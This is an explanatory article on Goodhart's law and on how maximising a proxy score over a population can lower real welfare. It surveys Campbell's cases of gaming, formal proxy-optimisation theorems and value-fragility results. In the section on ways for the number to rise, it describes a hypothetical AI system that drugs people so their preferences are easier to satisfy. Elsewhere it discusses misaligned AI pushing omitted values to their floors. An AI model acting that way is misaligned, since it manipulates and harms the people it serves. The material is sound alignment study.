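# Optimising a proxy score over a population: when measured welfare rises and real welfare falls

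## What it means to optimise a score over a population

Governments, employers and online platforms often guide their decisions with numbers that stand in for something they cannot measure directly. For example, a school system that wants educated children tracks test results, and a city that wants its residents to live well tracks incomes or clinic visits. Optimising such a number over a population means choosing rules, services and incentives for many people at once to make the number as high as possible. The number can keep rising even after those people have begun to do worse.

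The goal here is true welfare, meaning how well people's lives actually go, whether or not anyone measures it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that somebody maximises in place of the goal. Proxies for welfare are often composite scores, which weight several indicators about a person, such as earnings, school attendance and hours of volunteering, and combine them into one number. A contribution score is a composite score of what a person is deemed to give to others, to an employer or to society. An omitted attribute is anything that matters to welfare but that the score leaves out, including people. Scoring a population also requires an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many people's scores into the single number to maximise, usually their sum or average.

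Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches or pushes for higher values of the proxy. A clerk who compares three draft budgets applies little of it compared with software that searches millions of combinations of rules and adjusts them every week. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once someone uses it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant argue in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that artificial intelligence makes this old problem more pressing, because the problem matters more as the power used to raise the measure grows.

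### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

The American social scientist Donald Campbell and the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem independently. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) puts Campbell first. Campbell presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, and a journal reprinted the paper as Campbell (2011).

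According to Campbell's law, the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the social process it is meant to monitor. His police example shows both effects. Some American forces came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers corrupted the indicator by leaving complaints unrecorded or holding them back until they had solved the crime. They also corrupted justice by striking bargains in which a burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. Skolnick, Campbell's source, believed that many of those confessions were false. Campbell also noted that people distrusted Chicago's voting statistics but trusted its census figures. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, whereas politicians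 had made little use of the census until recently. He took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal".

In 1975, Goodhart warned in a discussion of UK monetary policy that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". This could happen when a central bank tries to steer the economy by such a regularity. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who took the idea from Keith Hoskin and applied it to British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). She argued that the spread of routine audits of teaching, research and administration had come to endanger academic life.

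Strathern's sentence is about measures. Proxy collapse is the loss of the statistical link between proxy and goal under pressure, and it can make a measure worthless without affecting the people it describes. Overoptimisation is worse, because it is the stage at which true welfare falls while the proxy still rises. Much recent theory is about distinguishing the two. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe formal work that tries to separate the cases in which optimising a proxy serves the goal from those in which it does damage.

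### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a single decision-maker, the regulator, who faces a set of possible states of the world. Each state s has a true value G(s) and a measured value M(s), but the regulator knows only M(s) well enough to act on. It picks a threshold c and permits only those states where M(s) is at least c. Raising c is one way to increase the optimisation pressure. They then distinguish four ways the relationship between M and G can break down.

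Regressional failure comes from noise, because a regulator who selects for high scores also selects for luck. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of a score's distance above the mean is luck. Campbell repeats a rumour about the same effect at the bottom of the scale, in remedial education. Programmes reportedly admitted only the children with the lowest results on a first test. Some of those children had just had a bad day, so the group's average rose on the second test whether or not anyone had taught them anything. Every inexact measure is subject to this effect, but it is mild. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the states with high scores are still better than the others on average, but by less than their scores suggest.

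Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a population into conditions that nobody observed when choosing the proxy. Suppose that, among residents who work between ten and forty hours a week, those who work longer also live better. A system that maximises hours will end up with ninety-hour weeks, which the original data don't cover. The scorer may have fitted too simple a curve to a narrow range, or the relationship between hours and welfare may really be different beyond that range. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) find this mechanism especially worrying because the proxy may show no sign of failing under weak optimisation.

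Causal failure happens when the regulator's action changes what connects the score to the goal. Suppose pupils' results on two tests are correlated, and a teacher drills the pupils in test-taking skills. Results on both tests may improve, but the remaining correlation depends on other factors and is probably weaker, so each result predicts the other less well. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the drilling need not leave pupils worse off. More drilling may simply achieve less, or at some point do harm.

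Adversarial failure requires other people with aims of their own. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell reports that they defended this by saying everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

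Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation grows stronger. That ordering fits an AI system searching a large space of plans, where a hostile strategy turns up only if the search is powerful enough to find one. It fits a scored population less well, because the police officers and the contractors were there from the start and their ingenuity emerged without a powerful search.

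### The system and the people it scores

Whenever somebody scores a population, there are two kinds of optimiser. The first is the system that maximises the population's score, which may be a ministry, a company, or software acting for either. The second is the people who try to raise their own scores. They are gaming the score if they raise it without making the improvement it is meant to show. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, a regulator can cause regressional, extremal and causal failure alone, and only adversarial failure requires anyone else to react.

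*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, after an algorithm has learned from honest data to make predictions about them. When the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights the algorithm puts on each item of data. In a simple version, if an item has weight b in the score and altering it by an amount m costs km²/2, a person who wants the highest score net of cost will choose m = b/k, which raises the score by bm = b²/k. Doubling the weight on an item quadruples the inflation, because people alter the item twice as much and each unit of alteration counts twice as much.

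The people who game a score are often intermediaries, such as teachers or police officers whose own ratings depend on other people's numbers. Campbell concluded that evaluators should compare policies and programmes but refuse to evaluate individual administrators, students or welfare recipients, because people can sabotage an evaluation and will try to if their careers and interests are at stake. A contribution score instead calculates the population's number from evaluations of individuals, which gives each of them a reason to interfere with it.

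The two optimisers also need different remedies. Audits and penalties can catch a resident who invents volunteering hours, but they do nothing about a system that accurately records a population it has pushed into overwork.

### Five ways for the number to rise

A higher total is compatible with very different events in people's lives:

- Lives improve, and the score picks it up.
- Effort moves to what the score counts. In an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, Campbell reports, the staff turned to quick, ineffective interviews.
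- Records change. After President Nixon's well-publicised crackdown on crime, police under-recorded offences and downgraded them to less serious categories, and in Campbell's judgement this was the campaign's main effect.
- The people themselves change. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences and then gives people a drug that makes them want only the drug, because the new preference is easier to satisfy.
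- Low scorers leave the count. If four residents score 2, 2, 2 and 10, their average is 4. Drop one of the residents who score 2 and the average rises to about 4.7, although nobody's life has changed for the better.

Real practices can combine features of these categories. When the employment office rated its staff by placements instead, they concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming". The neglected clients remained registered, but staff no longer worked with them. Someone who saw only the total could not tell these cases apart.

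### A town with four attributes

A small invented example shows how welfare can fall without any false records, noise or departures. Each resident of a town has four attributes: paid output, visible service, care of others, and health and rest. The squares of their values can sum to at most 100, which represents the resident's limited time and energy. Because the values are squared, raising an attribute by 1 uses more of the 100 units when the attribute is already high. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, and going from 7 to 8 uses 15. A resident's welfare is the sum of all four attributes. The contribution score is the sum of paid output and visible service, so care and health are the omitted attributes.

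The residents start at (1, 1, 7, 7), and a system begins to raise their scores.

| Paid output | Visible service | Care of others | Health and rest | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the score and welfare rise together. The score goes from 2 to 10 and welfare from 16 to 20, the most that the budget allows. After that, every further gain in score lowers welfare, and at the score's maximum welfare is 14.1, below where it started.

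One formula describes the whole path. If the two scored attributes are equal and the two omitted ones are equal, a resident who uses the full budget and has score S has welfare W = S + √(200 − S²), where the square root is the combined amount of care and health. At the start, care and health together fall by about a seventh of a point for each point added to the score. This rate rises to one point at (5, 5, 5, 5) and seven points at (7, 7, 1, 1). The last step in the table raises the score by 1 per cent and lowers welfare by 12 per cent.

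An evaluator who stopped collecting welfare data when the score reached 10 would have seen welfare rise whenever the score rose. Of the four mechanisms, this is closest to the extremal one, because the relationship holds in the range where people first observe it and reverses outside that range.

The result depends on where the town starts. If the residents had started at (5, 5, 5, 5), every increase in the score would have lowered their welfare. From (1, 1, 5, 5), with almost half the budget unused, the system could have raised the score from 2 to 10 without making them worse off. All residents in the example are also alike, so it doesn't show who gains and who loses.

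### How direct the evidence is

None of the works named so far documents an AI system that maximises a general contribution score over a whole society, so the case is best treated as hypothetical and the evidence about it as indirect. Formal models show that harm follows from certain assumptions, but not whether a real population satisfies them. In AI training experiments, researchers can track both the proxy and a stand-in for the goal, but they are scoring a model's behaviour rather than a person's life. Scoring systems in schools, police forces and welfare offices do involve real people, but the optimisers are mostly officials, the scores are narrower than a general contribution score, and the optimisation is much weaker than software can achieve. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) presents more recent real-world case studies and describes how online environments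 and business practices make the failures worse, though a harmful metric on a platform is still quite different from a score for a society.

If extremal failure shows no signs under weak optimisation pressure, the absence of visible harm from a score run by humans is poor evidence that an AI system could safely maximise the same score. Most of Campbell's cases involve gaming, so they cannot establish that a system's own search would hurt people who never tried to game anything.

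There are five views of why welfare falls. The first is that any score which omits something people value will fail under enough optimisation pressure, and the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have proved theorems supporting this claim. The second is that the outcome depends entirely on the discrepancy ξ in M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy and G the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives only a weak effect when ξ follows the normal curve. It derives a negative correlation between M and G among the top values of M when ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under the normal curve, and that tail is heavier than the goal's. The third view, closer to Campbell's, blames the response of the people scored, such as an employee who runs an AI tool only to climb a workplace leaderboard of AI usage.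 The fourth comes from critics of contribution scores, who object that what a person gives differs from how well that person's life goes, so even a complete and honest record of contribution would measure the wrong thing. The fifth blames the aggregation rule, because a sum can rise when one person's gain outweighs another's ruin.

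## The view that any incomplete score fails under enough optimisation

On this view, welfare falls because the score omits something people value. A system that optimises the score hard enough will eventually move resources from the omitted thing to what the score counts. This happens even if nobody cheats and the data are accurate.

In a much-quoted passage of *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may strongly dislike the result. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell applied the point to AI as a field. Engineers have long built systems to optimise a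 fixed, known objective, and he expects this approach to become untenable in real applications because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made a stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a detailed inheritance of human values shapes it. In his examples, losing a single value is enough to ruin the outcome. A mind with nearly all human values but no boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of helping a friend, but didn't care whether the friend existed, would have the feeling and help nobody. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says that "not every single blow" to human values would be this destructive,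 but that more than one could be. He also says the full defence is spread over three-quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, so the essay mostly gives his conclusion and some illustrations.

An argument against incomplete scores needs both Russell's claim about what an optimiser does and Yudkowsky's claim about how much it matters. The philosopher Sven Neth sets out the argument in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026): maximising a proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, that is bad, and therefore maximising a proxy is bad. The first premise has a simple proof, given some assumptions about resources, and most of the disagreement is about the second.

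### A model with nothing wrong except omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a human who wants to improve the world and a robot that does the work. The human stands for any designer and the robot for any AI system. Their model has five parts:

- A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number is the level of one attribute that the human values.
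- The utility U(s) is how good the state is for the human. It is continuous, and it rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- The cost C(s) represents limited resources. It is also continuous and also rises with every attribute. The world can afford a state only if C(s) ≤ 0.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ, or floor.
- The proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of them.

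The robot starts from an initial state and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as close as possible to its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route. The proxy has no measurement errors and nobody tries to raise their own score, so any harm in the model comes only from what the proxy leaves out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends online content, whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility and the limit on resources take the same form as in the town with four attributes, so when the system optimises revenue and engagement quality, utility again rises before it falls. They repeated the exercise with every other pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time utility eventually dropped below its starting level.

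### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there.

To see why, suppose the robot has settled at a state with the highest possible proxy, and that an omitted attribute such as rest is still above its floor. Lowering rest slightly doesn't change the proxy, which doesn't depend on rest, but it reduces the cost, which increases with every attribute. Because cost is continuous, a scored attribute such as paid output can then increase slightly without pushing the cost above its original level. This raises the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as high as possible, so rest must be at its floor. The same reasoning applies to every other omitted attribute.

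The proof doesn't involve utility, so it can't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the state may not even be worse than the alternatives, and Neth gives a case in which it is the best one available. Let the budget be x + y ≤ 5, let true utility be x + 2y, and let the score count only y. A system that maximises y will push x to its floor. This also maximises true utility, because each unit of resources moved from x to y adds 1 to it. The score therefore does no harm in this case, even though it omits something valuable.

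### What "arbitrarily costly" requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors for now, it requires that for every level of utility u, the set of states that are at least that good and that available resources allow is closed and bounded. Loosely, nobody can keep moving the world in one direction forever without running out of resources or falling below u.

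Neth's harmless case does not meet this condition. From any starting point, raising y by 1 and lowering x by 2 keeps true utility the same and reduces the cost, and one can repeat this step forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume compactness in their second theorem. They prove that for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility u, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually take utility down to u or below and keep it there, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that this guarantee can hold for all incomplete proxies only if compactness holds.

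The proof extends the previous one. A state is acceptable if its utility is at least u. The states that are both acceptable and feasible form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise a scored one. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state has a higher proxy value than any acceptable state, so it is unacceptable. A robot that keeps raising the proxy will therefore leave the acceptable states, whatever algorithm it uses.

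In this theorem, one first chooses an amount of harm and then assumes a floor low enough to permit it. If the floors are already fixed, the harm has a limit, which the theorem doesn't estimate. So optimisation can be "arbitrarily costly" only if an omitted attribute can keep falling. In the town, care and health can't go below zero, so maximising the score lowers welfare to 14.1 and no further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give more familiar conditions that guarantee compactness. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the cost of a little more of any attribute never drops below some positive minimum. The main idea is diminishing returns,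 as when another hour of paid work does less good for someone who already works sixty hours a week, and losing another hour of sleep does more harm to someone who already sleeps little.

### When the omitted attribute is a person

Neth observes that the attributes could also be the well-being of different people, in which case an omitted attribute is a person the score doesn't count. This reading assumes there is a correct way to weigh one person's welfare against another's, because U has to do so. Neth sets that problem aside because his argument applies even if somebody has solved it.

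He works through a case with two attributes, happiness and beauty. Let x instead be the welfare of a scored person and y the welfare of an unscored person. True welfare is x + y, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. Each extra point of welfare doubles the resources a person uses, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

In the best state, each person gets 10 units of resources, so x and y are both about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. A system that maximises x alone will push y down to 0. The unscored person still uses 1 unit, since 2^0 = 1, which leaves 19 for the scored person. Both x and the total are then about 4.25.

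Suppose both people start at 3, and the system uses up spare resources before it takes any from the unscored person.

| Scored person (x) | Unscored person (y) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

As the system takes more resources from the unscored person, the scored person gains less for each point of welfare the unscored person loses. The gain is about two-thirds of a point at first and only a nineteenth of a point by the end.

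If both people start at 2 instead, maximising x raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, even though the unscored person falls from 2 to the worst level possible. On the same kind of route, the total first rises to 6, when the scored person reaches 4 and the unscored person is still at 2. It then falls by about 1.75 as the system continues to maximise x.

Neth defines two measures of the loss from such a system. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible utility minus the utility at the proxy's maximum, which is about 2.40 here. Actual proxy loss is the utility at the starting point minus the utility at the proxy's maximum. It is 1.75 if the two people start at 3 and −0.25 if they start at 2. The ideal loss is also the most utility that anyone should give up to discover and maximise true welfare instead of the proxy, so surveying the unscored person and correcting the objective is worth doing if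 it uses up less than 2.40.

### Balance instead of compactness

Neth has two objections to compactness. Compactness holds in this example wherever the two people start, yet the pair who start at 2 end up better off because y can't fall below zero. A slightly lower floor would reverse that result. If y could fall to −0.3, maximising x would give a total of about 3.96, which is less than their starting total of 4. If y could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7. Compactness alone therefore doesn't determine whether a real population will end up worse off, because that depends on how low its floors are.

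The condition also rules out every utility function with a lower bound. Every feasible state is at least as good as that bound, and without floors the feasible states are unbounded, so they don't form a compact set. But a score can surely do harm even when utility has a lower bound. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, so equal welfare of about 3.32 is still best. Maximising x still pushes the unscored person to 0, but the theorem no longer applies.

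He proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome, because the proxy's maximum has all the omitted attributes at their floors. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy will eventually make things worse than doing nothing, which is a stronger result. In the two-person example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the two people start. Actual Balance holds if both start at 3, since every state with y = 0 has a total of at most 4.25, but it fails if both start at 2.

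Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining, in which each attribute is a party to negotiations over a fixed stock of resources. True utility represents the best settlement for all the parties, and the proxy represents the best settlement for only some of them. Minimal Balance then means that the best settlement for everyone gives something to at least one party the proxy leaves out. This is easy to accept when the parties are people. It would be strange to call a settlement the best one if it left carers, children and sick people with the least they could possibly have because they had low contribution scores or none.

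The new conditions also require less precise measurement of welfare. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. By contrast, rescaling utility can be enough to make Compactness fail, as the S-shaped function shows.

Actual Balance, however, is stricter than it needs to be. The condition fails in the town, even though maximising the score leaves the residents worse off than at the start. If only care fell to zero and the residents divided their budget equally among the other three attributes, their welfare would be about 17.3, up from 16 at the start. Maximising the score removes both care and health, and losing both leaves the residents worse off. Someone who checked the omitted attributes one at a time could conclude that the town was safe.

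### Small errors in a score that omits nothing

In the models so far, the score leaves out an attribute. Neth notes that a proxy can also include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how small such errors can be and still allow disaster.

Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an AI agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world. As its power grows without limit, the agent concentrates all probability on the states it values most. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if this process reduces expected human value to the lowest possible level, regardless of the initial conditions and the method of optimisation.

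In a world with a finite number of states, an error about a single state can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If human values run from 0 to 1 and no state is perfect, none gets exactly 1. An agent whose values match the human ones, except that it gives the worst state a 1, will bring about that state if it is powerful enough. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction. Humans give the four possible settings of the switches values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent's values match on the first three, but it gives the crash 1. Limiting the share of states on which agent and humans disagree would rule this out only if the limit were zero. With twenty switches of two positions each, there are more than a million settings, and an error about one of them would suffice. The requirement is looser if humans consider some states perfect, because a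 catastrophic agent must then be wrong about all of those states as well.

In a continuous world, the researchers may require the agent's values to be within any small distance of human values, with any probability short of certainty, and a catastrophic set of values will still pass. Cross and colleagues construct such a set by adding a spike to the human value function at its worst point, thin enough that random testing almost never finds it. The proof assumes that human values change continuously between states and that the testers sample from a spread-out distribution instead of checking particular points.

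Their third result is the most relevant to composite scores. It concerns an agent that cares about all the attributes humans care about and wants more of each, but may trade them off differently. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for any state on the frontier, some set of values of this kind leads the agent there. The agent can therefore end up in the state on the frontier that is worst for humans. For example, a restaurant's AI system might care about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, and still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

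The two-person example shows how large an error this takes when the score is a weighted sum. Suppose the score now includes both people but counts the first person's welfare three times as heavily as the second's. The system will settle at x ≈ 3.91 and y ≈ 2.32, with a total of 6.23, not far below the best total of 6.64. With a ratio of nineteen to one, it will push y to 0, as if the score had left the second person out. A moderate error in the weights therefore does only moderate harm, but including someone in the score does not protect them if their weight is small enough.

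Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values exist, but don't estimate how likely training is to produce them. They describe their spiked function as not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. In the attribute model, reaching the worst feasible state requires the set of feasible states to have an unusual shape.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values can tolerate some kinds of error. It considers a system that maximises the sum of human utility and some unrelated goal, and concludes that the system will still produce a good world as long as one unit of utility matters little to humans. Values would then be fragile while they are being defined, but fairly robust afterwards. The essay doesn't directly answer Cross and colleagues, because it assumes that the system has human utility exactly right and only has an extra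 goal. But it shows that the kind of error matters as well as its size.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the same problem by counting bits of information. They study objectives that depend only on the outcomes of an AI agent's actions, not on the actions themselves. A contribution score that a system maximises by any available means is one such objective.

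They define catastrophe by reference to two baselines. The first is the best performance possible for an agent whose behaviour reflects no knowledge of the world or of human preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, leaving things roughly as they were. The second is the performance of a highly capable agent that understands the world well and has an arbitrary objective, so it might rearrange everything in pursuit of something meaningless. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. Catastrophe in this model therefore comes from competence, since an incompetent agent can't do much damage.

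For a capable agent to stay above the threshold, its objective must contain at least this much information about human preferences:

I ≥ D(V† ‖ ε) / p

Here ε is the average performance of an agent with an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, applied to coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The last term, p, is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger. Designers don't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so they need to supply a long list of acceptable ones. On average, the agent will go through about 1/p of them before it finds one it can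 reach.

How much information the objective needs depends heavily on the values assumed. If V† is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would be no obstacle to a modern AI company. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger quantities. In their example of a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures how hard it is to find some acceptable outcome, which may be far easier than describing a particular one in full. If half of all outcomes were acceptable, finding one would take about one bit. For D to reach terabytes, acceptable outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

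The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good provides no information about any other. This assumption fits social policy poorly, because someone who learns that ninety-hour weeks ruin people's health in one town has learnt something about the next town. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes within a group are equally good, and the values of different groups are independent. They argue that the information required could still be enormous, because each group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome. They also accept that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they've identified it, but they think there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

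Their conclusion applies only when the objective is fixed and the agent is highly capable. They prove separately that a suitably limited agent can do better than the do-nothing baseline even with a crude objective.

### What might keep omitted attributes off the floor

Defenders of the view can reply that powerful AI systems will reach the conditions the theorems describe. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, repeats Russell's statement and adds that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. On this argument, good behaviour in ordinary cases offers little reassurance, because a system with many more options, including ones it has invented, will look for solutions outside those cases.

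Whether an optimiser goes to extremes depends on its goal, though. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that maximising some variables will probably have this effect if it takes them to values that wouldn't occur naturally. If a system only needs to keep them at plausible values, Russell's claim is less obvious and needs a separate argument. For example, a city might want every household's contribution score to reach 50, rather than want the highest possible total.

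A more serious problem is that the theorems assume every attribute competes with every other for resources. In real populations, people often depend on one another. One commenter on *On the fragility of values* remarked that nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, but the modern world makes a great deal of it anyway. Good things can be by-products too. Suppose the unscored person in the two-person example cares for the scored person's children, so x can never exceed y + 2. Maximising x now gives x = 4 and y = 2. The system leaves the unscored person well above the floor because the scored person needs the help, and the total is 6 instead of 4.25. The first theorem doesn't apply, since taking resources from the carer no longer frees anything for the scored person. This protection would end if the system found a substitute for the carer that needed fewer resources, because the limit on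 x would disappear and y would fall to 0 again.

A system may also have less control than it has in the models. Neth notes that events outside the optimiser's influence might prevent it from driving the omitted attributes all the way down, although he thinks it unwise to rely on this. Residents who refuse to work more than fifty hours a week would be one such obstacle.

None of the theorems gives a speed. Theorem 1 describes the state in which the robot finally settles, and Theorem 2 describes what eventually happens. Neth notes this himself, and says that estimating the rate would require further assumptions about the route the optimiser takes. In the table above, the scored person reaches 4, which is 94 per cent of the highest possible score, with the total no lower than at the start. A system that stopped there would have done no net harm, though it would have moved a point of welfare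 from one person to the other. The model also allows a more destructive route, in which the robot takes everything from the unscored person on the first day and only later finds a use for it.

The likelihood of harm is equally uncertain. Calculating it requires knowing how probable each kind of faulty score is. Cross and colleagues considered assuming that simpler value functions are more probable, as some evidence about machine learning suggests. They found that the likelihood of harm could then take almost any value, depending on the formal language used to define simplicity.

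## The view that failure depends on the errors in the score

Two scores can track welfare equally well today and still have very different effects once a system maximises them. On this view, the difference depends on how common large errors are in each score, where the error is ξ in M = G + ξ, M is the score and G is real welfare. If large errors are rare enough, a system can optimise an imperfect score very hard and still raise welfare, but if they are more common, the highest scores consist mostly of error.

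Most models of this kind treat optimisation as choosing the options that score above a cut-off, as Manheim and Garrabrant do. These options may be people, policies or budgets.

### Picking the highest score picks overestimates

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value and take that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even if the errors in the estimates average out to zero. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are each worth exactly 0. If each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

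The same thing happens with people. Suppose three residents each contribute 50 points, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 10. The top score will average about 58.5. With a hundred such residents it will average about 75, and with a thousand about 82, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of residents.

Nobody loses anything in this example, since all the residents are equally good. The curse is weaker when the true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) found that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, and this still held after they corrected an error in their simulation.

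Real losses appear when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $2, and five actions worth −$20 each, whose estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Picking the highest estimate selects one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. A city could make this mistake if it had precise data on the effects of office work and poor data on the effects of care. Care policies would fill both the top and the bottom of its ranking, whatever they were worth.

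Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the decision-maker moves each estimate towards the average for such options, and moves noisier estimates further. In the example, the true values average −$5 and have a standard deviation of $15. An estimate of $100 for one of the noisy actions would fall to about −$3, while an estimate of $12 for one of the precisely measured actions would hardly change. The remedy needs good figures for the average, the spread and the noise. Arbital objects that a search over a very wide range of options will find and exploit any flaw in those figures too.

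When all the estimates are equally noisy, the failure is the regressional kind that Manheim and Garrabrant described. Under a normal distribution, high scorers are still better than the rest on average.

### Three kinds of error with the same correlation

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, examines what happens with other distributions. A system ranks options by M and keeps only the top share α. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how strongly M and G remain correlated within that group as α shrinks. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the goal, so options are equally prone to large errors whether their true value is good or bad.

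A worked example shows how much the type of error matters. In this example, the true welfare of the options is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and follows a normal distribution, an exponential distribution or a power law whose density at size x is proportional to x^−3.5. The correlation between score and welfare is about 0.945 in all three cases. The table gives the average welfare of the options that the system keeps.

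| Share kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

With normal errors, harder selection keeps helping, though by less and less. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case where the goal is also normal, and find that the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers goes to zero extremely slowly. The average goal value keeps rising throughout. If the overall correlation is 0.9, the top 1 per cent by score average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, and the top one in a million average about 4.45.

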